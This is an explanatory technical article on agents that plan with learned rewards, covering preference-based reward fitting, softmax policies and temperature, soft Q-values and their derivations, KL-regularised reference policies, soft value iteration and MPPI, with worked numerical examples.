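# Planning with a learned reward: softmax policies, temperature and reward-model errors

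## What are the parts of an agent that plans with a learned reward?

An agent that plans with a learned reward, whether a robot or a piece of software, has two parts that are learned from data. One predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way, and the other scores each predicted outcome. Before each move, the agent simulates several possible courses of action, adds up the scores along each, and uses the totals to choose its move. This method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting for numerical rewards.

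Engineers learn the score from data when they cannot write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores highly but isn't what anyone wanted. People can still recognise good behaviour when they see it, so a reward can be learned from their judgements.

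### States, actions and rewards

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) built an agent that drives a car around a track in a small racing game. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here an image of the car and the track around it. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, here steer, accelerate or brake. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Some policies give one action in each state a probability of 1, so the agent always takes the same action in the same state.

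A *reward* is a number attached to taking an action in a state. Kazantzidis and colleagues scored a car +10 for each new patch of track it reached and −1 for veering onto the grass or the kerb. They used this score only to evaluate the finished agent, not to train it, so in their experiment it stands in for the *true reward*, written r. The true reward is the score the designers would give if they could judge every case correctly.

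Single rewards matter less than what they add up to. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory (a run of states and actions), with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Suppose the car reaches a new patch, then another, then slides onto the grass. With γ = 0.9, the return of those three steps is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 1 = 18.19. A reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 1, future rewards are not discounted, but the return stays finite as long as the task ends.

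The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s now and following a given policy afterwards. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average of its Q-values, each weighted by the probability that the policy takes that action. The two quantities fit together step by step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

An action can therefore have a poor reward and a high Q-value, as braking before a bend does. The Q-value also depends on the policy followed afterwards, so the same turn of the wheel has a higher Q-value if a competent driver then takes over than if a driver who acts at random does. A *greedy* policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

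### The two learned parts

The *dynamics model*, also called a world model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of earlier drives that contained no rewards. Raw images are hard to predict directly, so one network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, a *latent state*, and a second network predicts the next latent state. The second network outputs a probability distribution over next states because the same action can have more than one outcome. If every action has only one possible outcome, the dynamics are *deterministic*.

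The *learned reward*, or reward model, is a function, fitted to data, that scores states and actions. It is written r̂ ("r-hat"), where the hat marks an estimate of r. The data can come from human judgments or other sources. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes TD-MPC, a robot control method that learns a reward model alongside a dynamics model and several estimates of the Q-value. Its reward model predicts the immediate reward from the latent state.

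The dynamics model describes how the world behaves, and the reward describes what someone wants from it. Because the two are separate, an engineer can change the reward and keep the dynamics model. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* for an agent that faces one task after another. Each new task brings a new reward function, and the planner keeps using the dynamics it has already learned. A fixed policy can't be adapted this way, because its training combines the dynamics and the reward.

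### One decision, step by step

With both parts in place, the racing agent makes a decision as follows.

1. It observes the track and compresses the image into a latent state.
2. It generates a batch of candidate action sequences, each as long as the *planning horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead.
3. It runs every sequence through the dynamics model, which yields one simulated trajectory per sequence.
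4. It scores each simulated step with r̂ and sums the scores into a predicted return.
5. It picks the sequence with the highest predicted return and carries out only the first action, or the first few.
6. It observes the track again and starts over.

Say the agent compares three sequences of three steps before a bend. Full throttle scores 2, 2 and −3, a total of 1. Steady speed scores 1, 1 and 0, a total of 2. Braking first scores 0, 1 and 3, a total of 4. The agent brakes, even though braking has the lowest score on the first step. After a moment, it discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one.

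The agent discards most of each plan because predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, and a new observation replaces a guess about where the car is with its actual position. Control engineers call this procedure *model predictive control*. It is also called receding-horizon control because the horizon moves forward with the agent.

An agent can also use the two learned parts without planning at every step. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes such planning from a second approach, in which the agent first trains a policy on experience simulated by the dynamics model, then acts directly, without any search. Choosing each action then takes much less computation. However, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a planner can fit its action to its current state, while a policy trained in advance has to generalise from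 the states in its training data.

Many planners don't simply take the best-scoring candidate. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied simulated robots whose planner generates 256 sequences of 20 actions at each step, all random variations on what a trusted policy would do. The planner gives each sequence a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted return, then executes the first action of the weighted average. A setting called the temperature decides how strongly the weights favour the sequences with the highest predicted returns.

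### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Asking people to score an agent's behaviour gives inconsistent numbers, because one person may give a seven where another gives a five. Christiano and colleagues instead showed contractors two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments with human labellers needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or incomparable, which excluded the pair.

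A formula has to connect these answers to a reward. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. Write R̂(A) for the sum of r̂ over all the steps of clip A. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R̂(A)) / [exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))]

where exp is the exponential function. Dividing through by exp(R̂(A)) gives the form in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(B) − R̂(A))), which shows that only the difference between the two sums counts. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

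If clip A has a summed learned reward of 2 and clip B has 1, then exp(2) = 7.39, exp(1) = 2.72, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. The training penalty for each actual answer is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. An optimisation routine adjusts r̂ to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons. People never score individual steps, but r̂ learns scores for them because the same kinds of step appear in many clips, some preferred and some not, and r̂ is fitted to all the comparisons at once.

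Labellers sometimes make mistakes, and a mistake on an obvious pair would heavily penalise the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71, and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, however much the clips' rewards differ.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also adapted the labels to reflect why a person preferred a clip. If the person rejects a clip because it is unsafe, the preferred clip can get a label of 1. If both clips are safe and one is merely better, the label can be 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the two sums differ by ln 3, about 1.1, whereas a label of 1 always fits slightly better as the gap widens. The learned scores of two clips therefore differ more when one is rejected for a safety violation than when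 it is rejected for slow driving.

Comparisons don't fully determine the zero point and scale of r̂, and this matters once a temperature is involved. Adding 5 to both sums changes no predicted probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Doubling both sums changes the prediction from 0.73 to 0.88, so the fit will settle on some scale, but that scale depends largely on how consistently people answered and is only weak evidence of how much better one clip was. Bakshi and Bose treat the labels as fixing a plan's return only up to scale and offset, and they standardise their reward model's output before planning with it. Christiano and colleagues did much the same.

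Learned rewards are best known for their use in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and a training procedure then raises the language model's score on that reward. Lambert calls the learned reward a proxy at best, and errors in it will matter as much for a planner as for a language model.

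### From scores to probabilities

A greedy planner uses only the ranking of its Q-values. A *softmax policy*, also called a Boltzmann policy, uses their sizes as well, and takes each action with probability

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / [sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b]

The positive number τ is the *temperature*. The formula should look familiar: Bradley-Terry is a softmax over two clips with τ = 1.

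For three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Halving the temperature doubles every exponent and sharpens the choice, and doubling the temperature flattens it:

| Temperature τ | Action with Q = 2 | Action with Q = 1 | Action with Q = 0 | Entropy | KL divergence from uniform |
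|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

As τ approaches zero, the policy becomes greedy (ties aside). As τ grows, the policy approaches uniform, with probability 1/3 for each of the three actions. Adding a constant to all the Q-values does not change the policy, and multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. A temperature therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the reward, which comparisons do not fix.

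*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is minus the sum of π(a) ln π(a) over the actions, which is zero when one action is certain and ln n when n actions are equally likely. For three actions the maximum is ln 3 = 1.10, and the policy at τ = 2 is already close to it. A *soft Q-value* is the ordinary Q-value plus the entropy of the policy at later steps, weighted by τ.

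The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it compares a policy π with a *reference policy* ρ, a trusted starting policy that π should not stray from without good reason. The divergence of π from ρ is the sum of π(a) ln[π(a)/ρ(a)] over all actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π ever takes an action that ρ never takes. Swapping the two policies can change the value. At τ = 1, the divergence of the softmax policy from the uniform one is 0.27, and in the other direction it is 0.31. When the reference is uniform, the divergence is ln n minus the entropy of π, so the divergence and entropy columns of the table add up to 1.10 in every row.

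### The two-corridor example

A robot stands at a junction. It can take the left or right corridor, and neither move earns a reward. Each corridor ends at two doors. The robot opens one, collects the reward behind it and stops.

| Corridor | Door | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | First | 1.0 |
| Left | Second | 0 |
| Right | First | 0.9 |
| Right | Second | 0.9 |

The dynamics are deterministic, so the robot always ends up in the corridor it chose and behind the door it opened. The discount factor is 1. We first assume that the learned dynamics model predicts every move correctly and that the learned reward r̂ gives each door its true reward.

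A greedy planner works backwards from the doors. In the left corridor it would open the first door, so that corridor has a value of 1.0. In the right corridor either door gives 0.9. The first move earns nothing, so the Q-values at the junction are 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 for left and 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 for right. The planner goes left, opens the first door and earns 1.0.

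## Why does a softmax over soft Q-values give the optimal stochastic policy?

A softmax over soft Q-values is the optimal policy when the objective adds a bonus for entropy to the return. Both the softmax formula and the soft Q-values inside it follow from that bonus. Without it, the agent has no reason to act at random, because putting probability on any action without the highest Q-value lowers its average return. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) points out that the usual objective, return alone, always has a deterministic optimal policy, at least when the agent can observe the full state.

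### One decision

Start with a single state, n actions and fixed Q-values. The agent chooses the probabilities π(a) to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) + τ H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The temperature τ acts as an exchange rate: the agent will give up τ units of expected return for one more unit of entropy. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this. Subtract λ(Σ π(a) − 1) from J, then set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

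Q(a) − τ ln π(a) − τ − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) × exp(−1 − λ/τ)

The second factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it must equal 1 divided by the sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b, which gives the softmax. No probability is negative, because exponentials are positive. J is concave, so this single stationary point is the maximum. In *Lecture 5b* of his reinforcement learning course, Poupart (2025) skips the multiplier λ and rescales the probabilities at the end, which works because λ affects only the common factor.

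Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use another derivation, which also gives the loss from following any other policy. They expand the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the softmax policy π\*. With an entropy bonus, their result reads

J(π) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(a)/τ) − τ KL(π from π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so the softmax is the unique best policy. The first term, called the *soft value* V, is therefore the highest J any policy can reach.

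In the earlier example of three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the soft value at τ = 1 is ln 11.11 = 2.41. The softmax policy reaches it with an expected Q of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83. The greedy policy has J = 2, and the uniform policy has J = 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. They fall short of the soft value by 0.41 and 0.31, which equal their KL divergences from the softmax policy.

With n actions, the soft value lies between the highest Q-value and that value plus τ ln n, and it reaches the upper limit when all the actions tie. In *Soft Q(λ)*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) use this bound for τ = 1 to explain why the operation is called a soft maximum.

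The same policy also solves a problem that doesn't specify how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) fix the expected Q-value in advance and look for the policy with the highest entropy that achieves it. The unique solution is again a softmax, with 1/τ as the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint.

### Many decisions

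Over several steps, the agent collects an entropy bonus in every state it visits. It maximises the expected sum of

γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(π in state sₜ)]

An action affects later entropy as well as rewards, because some actions lead to states with several good options and others to states with only one. The soft Q-value of an action a includes this later entropy but not the entropy of the current choice, because the agent has already chosen a.

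The solution works backwards. The last decision is the problem just solved, and the best attainable total there is V. One step earlier, action a yields its reward and then, at best, the soft value of the next state. That sum takes the place of Q(a) in another one-step problem, whose solution is again a softmax. Repeating the argument gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

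V(s) = τ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

A greedy planner uses the same equations with V(s) equal to the highest Q-value. The soft version replaces that maximum with the logarithm of summed exponentials, or *log-sum-exp*, which approaches the maximum as τ approaches zero.

A task that never ends has no last decision to start from, so Haarnoja and colleagues use policy improvement instead. They start with any policy, compute its soft Q-values, and build a new policy as the softmax over them. By the one-step result, using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as good as using the old one throughout. Repeating this argument for each later step shows that the new policy is at least as good from every state. If the procedure can't improve a policy, that policy must already be the softmax over its own soft Q-values.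 Poupart gives the same proof on his slides. One line there swaps the two policies in the KL divergence, but the proof still holds because the divergence is non-negative in either order.

In the two-corridor example, at τ = 0.5, the soft values of the corridors are

left: 0.5 × ln(exp(1.0/0.5) + exp(0)) = 0.5 × ln 8.39 = 1.063

right: 0.5 × ln(2 × exp(0.9/0.5)) = 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 2 = 1.247

The first move gives no reward and γ is 1, so these values are also the soft Q-values at the junction. The soft policy goes right with probability 1/(1 + exp((1.063 − 1.247)/0.5)) = 0.59, whereas the greedy planner always went left.

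The change has two causes. In the left corridor, the agent's randomness makes it open the empty door 12% of the time, so its expected reward there is 0.881, less than the 0.9 on the right. The right corridor also gives higher entropy, ln 2 = 0.69 against 0.37 on the left, because the agent chooses evenly between two equally good doors.

### Soft and ordinary Q-values

A common shortcut, often called *Boltzmann exploration*, is to compute ordinary Q-values, which assume greedy behaviour at every later step, and apply a softmax to them. At the junction the ordinary Q-values are 1.0 and 0.9, so this policy goes right with probability 0.45.

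As Haarnoja and colleagues explain, Boltzmann exploration rewards randomness only at the current step, so it doesn't steer the agent towards states with several good options. Boltzmann exploration also gives the left corridor a value of 1.0, which the agent would get only if it stopped randomising at the doors. The table compares three policies at τ = 0.5, assuming that both softmax policies also use a softmax at the doors.

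| Policy | Probability of going right | Expected return | Total entropy | Return + τ × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | 0.45 | 0.889 | 1.20 | 1.490 |
| Softmax over soft Q-values | 0.59 | 0.892 | 1.24 | 1.510 |

The soft policy has the highest total, as it must. It also earns slightly more reward than the shortcut, because it less often enters the corridor where a random choice loses a lot of reward. But the greedy policy earns the most reward. The soft policy is optimal only if entropy is worth τ per unit, which the derivation does not justify.

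The soft policy prefers the right corridor only when τ is above about 0.144. At that temperature the two soft values are equal, because exp(1/τ) + 1 = 2 × exp(0.9/τ). The left corridor's empty door has almost no weight there, so the policy switches to the left corridor roughly when the good door outweighs the two slightly worse doors on the right. This requires exp(0.1/τ) > 2, or τ < 0.1/ln 2. The softmax over ordinary Q-values favours the left corridor at every temperature.

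### Whole paths

With deterministic dynamics and γ = 1, the soft policy has a simple description in terms of complete paths. The probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities, so the exponents (Q − V)/τ add up. Each Q equals the reward plus the V of the next state, and the next step subtracts that same V. Everything cancels except the rewards and the soft value of the starting state:

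P(path) = exp(return/τ) / exp(V(start)/τ)

Each path therefore has probability proportional to exp(return/τ), wherever its branches lie. In the two-corridor example the four paths have these weights at τ = 0.5:

| Path | Return | exp(return/τ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first door | 1.0 | 7.39 | 0.36 |
| Left, second door | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Right, first door | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.295 |
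| Right, second door | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.295 |

Adding the two paths on the right gives 0.59 again.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the path formula in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* while working on the reverse problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Many distributions over paths can match the same observations, so they chose the one with the highest entropy to avoid assuming any preferences beyond those in the data. In their small example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One separates at the start, while the other two share their first stretch of road. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. A softmax over ordinary Q-values gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because it splits the probability at each junction without counting the routes beyond it.

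They tested both models on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using a map of more than 300,000 road segments. The path model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance of routes held back for testing, slightly more than the 77.3% for the softmax over ordinary Q-values. The average log probability of the held-back routes improved more, from −7.91 to −6.85, so the path model made a typical route almost three times as probable. The study measures how well each model predicts drivers, so it isn't evidence that an agent should choose its own actions this way.

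The path formula fails when transitions are random, because it weights actions as if the agent could choose the random outcome. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 2 or 0 with equal chance. Both have an expected reward of 1, so the soft policy takes each with probability 0.5. The path formula instead weights each outcome by its chance times exp(reward/τ). Again at τ = 0.5, the gamble has weight 0.5 × exp(4) + 0.5 × exp(0) = 27.8, against exp(2) = 7.4 for the safe action, so the formula gives the gamble a probability of 0.79.

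Ziebart and colleagues use weights of this kind for random transitions and present the result as an approximation for cases where randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) likewise restricts the simple path formula to deterministic dynamics. The formula also fails when the discount factor is below 1, because each step adds the next state's discounted V but the following step subtracts that V in full, so the two no longer cancel.

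Where the formula does hold, it makes planning easier. Write z(s) for exp(V(s)/τ). The soft Bellman equation becomes

z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)/τ) × z(next state)

which is linear in the unknown z. At the junction, z is 8.39 + 12.10 = 20.49, the sum of the four path weights. Emanuel Todorov used this kind of transformation in his *linearly solvable* decision problems of 2006. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies his method to a mobile robot, with continuous states and random noise in the movements. In Todorov's setting the noise causes no trouble, because the agent pays for changing the probabilities of the next states themselves.

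### Why repeated updates converge

If an agent can return to earlier states, the Q-values in the soft Bellman equation depend on each other in a loop, so a planner can't compute them in a single backward pass. Instead, it starts from any guess for the Q-values, uses the equation to update the value of every state and action, and repeats.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) proves that these updates converge. Suppose two tables of Q-values differ by at most ε in any entry. Adding ε to every Q-value in a state multiplies each exponential by exp(ε/τ), which raises the soft value by ε. Since the soft value never falls when a Q-value rises, the soft values from the two tables differ by at most ε. The update multiplies this difference by γ, so the new tables differ by at most γε. With γ = 0.9, the gap between any two starting guesses falls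 below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

Two different solutions can't exist, because an update would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together. This argument holds only when γ is below 1. The two-corridor example has γ = 1, but the robot stops after two moves, so two rounds of updates give the exact values.

The result depends on the log-sum-exp. Another natural way to value a state is to average its Q-values, weighted by their softmax probabilities, without the entropy bonus. Asadi and Littman showed that this average can change by more than the Q-values do. In the left corridor, the average is 0.881 at τ = 0.5. If the reward behind the first door rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the average rises by 0.109, more than the reward did, because the door is worth more and the agent also opens it more often. In the soft value, the loss of entropy cancels the effect of the shifted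 probabilities, so the same change raises it by only 0.089.

In a task with loops, this extra sensitivity can reinforce itself, because a higher estimate makes an action more likely, which raises the value of the state, which in turn supports the higher estimate. Asadi and Littman built a task with two states and two actions in which the averaged update has two fixed points when γ = 0.98 and τ is about 0.06. They then ran SARSA, which updates each Q-value from the next action the agent actually takes, and its estimates moved back and forth between the two fixed points without settling.

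Their remedy, *mellowmax*, is τ times the log of the average of exp(Q/τ) over the n actions, which equals the soft value minus τ ln n. The convergence proof above applies to it unchanged, and in the same task it quickly reached a single fixed point. They wanted a policy whose plain expected Q-value equals the mellowmax value, so they had to compute a separate temperature for each state. An agent that includes entropy in its objective doesn't need this step, because the softmax at the original τ achieves the soft value.

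Losing the guarantee doesn't always hurt performance in practice. Deep Q-networks estimate Q-values with a neural network and normally use the maximum Q-value in their training targets. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) replaced that maximum with the softmax-weighted average, changed nothing else, and reported better test scores. So the example with two fixed points shows a problem that can occur, but it is a poor guide to how often that problem occurs.

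### Starting from a reference policy

An entropy bonus treats all actions alike before their Q-values come in. The designers can instead penalise departures from a reference policy ρ. The agent then maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π from ρ)

This has the same effect as adding τ ln ρ(a) to each Q-value and keeping the entropy bonus, so the earlier derivation carries over:

π(a) = ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ ρ(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)

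The soft value becomes τ ln Σ ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ). When planning over several steps, the same formulas apply in each state, with soft Q-values that subtract the later KL penalties. The optimal policy gives probability zero to any action that ρ never takes, however high its Q-value is.

Suppose the trusted policy goes left at the junction 90% of the time and opens either door with equal probability. At τ = 0.5 the corridors' soft values are now 0.717 for the left and 0.9 for the right. The new policy goes right with probability 0.1 × exp(1.8) / [0.1 × exp(1.8) + 0.9 × exp(1.434)] = 0.14. The right corridor has the higher soft value, but at this temperature the difference raises the probability of going right only from 0.10 to 0.14.

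A uniform reference policy ρ gives the same policy as an entropy bonus when every state has the same number of actions. Otherwise the two can differ considerably. If the right corridor has ten doors instead of two, all worth 0.9, its soft value with an entropy bonus rises to 2.05, and the agent goes right with probability 0.88. With a uniform ρ, the soft value stays at 0.9 and the probability at 0.59. Splitting one action into several near-copies therefore changes the behaviour of an agent with an entropy bonus, even though the agent can do nothing new.

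Fox and colleagues used a reference policy, ρ, to avoid premature choices. Early in learning, an action may have the highest estimated value only because its value is overestimated, so their method, G-learning, stays close to ρ at first and relies more on the Q-values as data accumulate. They advise that ρ should contain everything the designers know about the task and nothing more. For example, a robot's reference policy might make driving into walls unlikely but still possible. A wrong reference policy can slow learning.

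The penalty need not reduce return by much. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, tested a planner of this type on decision trees seven levels deep, with two branches at every state and random costs. With a uniform reference policy, the planner found paths whose average cost was close to the lowest possible.

### From exact equations to neural networks

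The same objective appeared in several fields before deep reinforcement learning. Mahajan and Seymour trace it to work in control theory by Kappen and Todorov in the mid-2000s. Ziebart applied it to learning from demonstrations, and Fox and colleagues learned the soft values from experience without a model of the dynamics. All of this work either addressed only small problems or restricted the form of the policy.

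Haarnoja and colleagues extended the softmax policy to robots with continuous actions, such as the torque at each joint. The sum over actions then becomes an integral, and actions can't be drawn directly from the softmax. Their method, *soft Q-learning*, trains one neural network to estimate soft Q-values and a second to turn random noise into actions that approximately follow the softmax over those values.

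In the simplest test, a point on a plane could move to any of four equally good goals. Across different runs, the soft policy reached all four, while a policy trained with DDPG, a standard method that learns deterministic policies, reached only one. The next test simulated a swimming snake that earned reward for speed in either direction, plus a bonus for crossing a finish line ahead of it. Every soft policy eventually swam forward, compared with 80% of the DDPG policies. In a maze with one of its two passages blocked, every soft policy found the way through, compared with 60% for DDPG.

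These results support training a policy that gives probability to several actions. They are weaker evidence for soft Q-values in particular, because the experiments compared the policy only with a deterministic one. A softmax over ordinary Q-values, which wasn't tested, might have explored just as well.

Soft Q-values also connect two families of learning algorithm that look quite different. Q-learning improves its estimates of Q-values and derives a policy from them. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises its expected return. With a reference policy, the soft equations give

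Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ ln[π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)]

so a table of soft Q-values is the same thing as a policy together with one value per state, and changing the Q-values changes the policy.

Schulman and colleagues showed that this connection holds exactly during training. When the agent draws its actions from the current softmax policy, the gradient of the squared error in soft Q-learning splits into two parts. The first is −τ times the policy gradient for the return minus the KL penalty, so reducing the error improves the policy. The second corrects the estimate of V. On Atari games, their Q-learning method closely matched the progress of A3C, a well-known policy gradient method. *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q* (Richemond, 2017) derives the equivalence more briefly through convex duality, but its argument is rigorous only for single decisions.

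The requirement that the agent draw its actions from the softmax policy matters most when it learns from several steps at a time. Mahajan and Seymour note that the multi-step estimate of Schulman and colleagues is biased if the actions come from any other policy, such as an older version of the agent. They derive an update that removes this requirement by averaging over the actions the softmax policy would have taken, but they have not yet tested it in experiments.

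## How does a planner compute soft Q-values in a learned model?

If a task has few enough states and actions, a planner can store every soft Q-value in a table and apply the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Most tasks have too many states for this, so practical planners use approximations. Some sample whole action sequences, some grow a search tree from the current state, and others train neural networks on simulated experience. Several of the best-known planners never compute soft Q-values, although their policies come close to a softmax.

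### Value iteration on a table

*Soft value iteration* needs the learned reward r̂(s, a) and the learned probability p̂(s′|s, a) of each next state s′:

```
set V(s) = 0 for every state s
repeat:
    for every state s and action a:
        Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ × sum over s' of p̂(s'|s,a) × V(s')
    for every state s that is not an end state:
        m = highest Q(s,a) over actions a
        V_new(s) = m + τ × ln( sum over a of exp((Q(s,a) - m)/τ) )
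    change = largest difference between V_new and V
    V = V_new
until change < tolerance
policy: π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) - V(s))/τ)
```

Haarnoja and colleagues call these two updates soft Q-iteration. The learned reward appears in the line for Q, and the temperature appears in the soft value and the final policy. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials small without changing the soft value. Without the subtraction, a Q-value of 10 at τ = 0.01 would require exp(1000), which overflows ordinary computer arithmetic.

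In the two-corridor example at τ = 0.5, the first round gives the corridors their correct soft values, 1.063 and 1.247. The junction gets only 0.347, because its Q-values still use the corridors' initial values of zero. The second round raises it to 1.510, and the third changes nothing, so the loop stops.

Apart from errors in r̂ and p̂, the only error comes from stopping the loop at a tolerance. If γ is below 1, each value then differs from the exact answer by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. With γ = 0.99, a last change of 0.001 can leave an error of almost 0.1, as large as the difference between the two corridors.

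The main obstacle is the size of the table. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible values, and the planner has to visit all of them in every round.

### Why continuous actions need a sampler

The sum of exponentials is also hard to compute when there are many actions or the actions are continuous. A robot arm with seven joints and ten torque settings per joint has ten million actions in every state. If the torques vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, which has no closed-form solution when Q is a neural network. Even if the planner could compute the integral, it would still need a way to sample actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ).

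Haarnoja and colleagues estimate the integral by *importance sampling*. They draw actions from a convenient distribution q, divide each exp(Q(a)/τ) by q(a), and average the results. The soft value is τ times the log of that average. A uniform q works poorly when a robot has many joints, because most of the sampled actions are useless.

The ideal sampling distribution q is the softmax policy. Its probabilities are exp((Q − V)/τ), so the ratio exp(Q/τ)/q equals exp(V/τ) for every action, and a single draw gives the exact soft value. But the planner still needs a way to draw from that policy. One standard method is a Markov chain, a random walk over actions that eventually visits each one in proportion to its probability. Haarnoja and colleagues rejected this as too slow for an agent acting in real time and trained their sampling network instead.

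### Sampling and weighting whole action sequences

*Model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI, samples whole plans. The planner starts from its current plan, such as the next 20 steering commands, and makes many copies with random noise added to each command. It runs each copy through the dynamics model and sums the learned rewards into a return R. Copy i then gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ/λ) / [sum of exp(Rⱼ/λ) over all copies j]

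and the weighted average of the copies becomes the new plan. The agent carries out the first action and starts again. Control engineers usually write costs instead of rewards, which puts a minus sign in the exponent. Their λ is the temperature.

The racing car's three plans before the bend had predicted returns of 1 for full throttle, 2 for steady speed and 4 for braking. At λ = 1 their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If full throttle is +1, steady speed 0 and full braking −1, the weighted average of the plans' first commands is −0.80, so the car brakes hard. At λ = 4 the weights are 0.23, 0.29 and 0.48, and the average is only −0.25. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) describes the same pattern for a self-driving vehicle, in which a low λ rejects many samples and a high λ gives nearly a plain average.

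The added noise acts as a reference policy. The 2025 tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* shows that the ideal distribution over plans minimises expected cost plus λ times the KL divergence from a prior. MPPI samples plans from such a prior, then weights them according to their costs.

If the prior describes the system with no control applied, departing from it takes control effort, so a higher λ also penalizes effort more. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* changes the prior so that the effort penalty becomes λ(1 − α), where α is adjustable. Engineers can then double λ from 0.5 to 1 and keep the penalty at 0.1 by raising α from 0.8 to 0.9.

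Averaging plans works when the good ones are close together, but it can fail when they are far apart. In the two-corridor example, where −1 means left and +1 means right, sampling the four paths equally often and weighting them at λ = 0.5 gives the soft policy's probabilities, 0.41 for left and 0.59 for right. The average command is then 0.18, which steers the robot into the wall between the corridors, whereas a softmax policy would have picked one corridor.

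MPPI also leaves out rewards after the last simulated step unless engineers add an estimate of the value from that point on. It can miss a good plan if no random copy resembles it.

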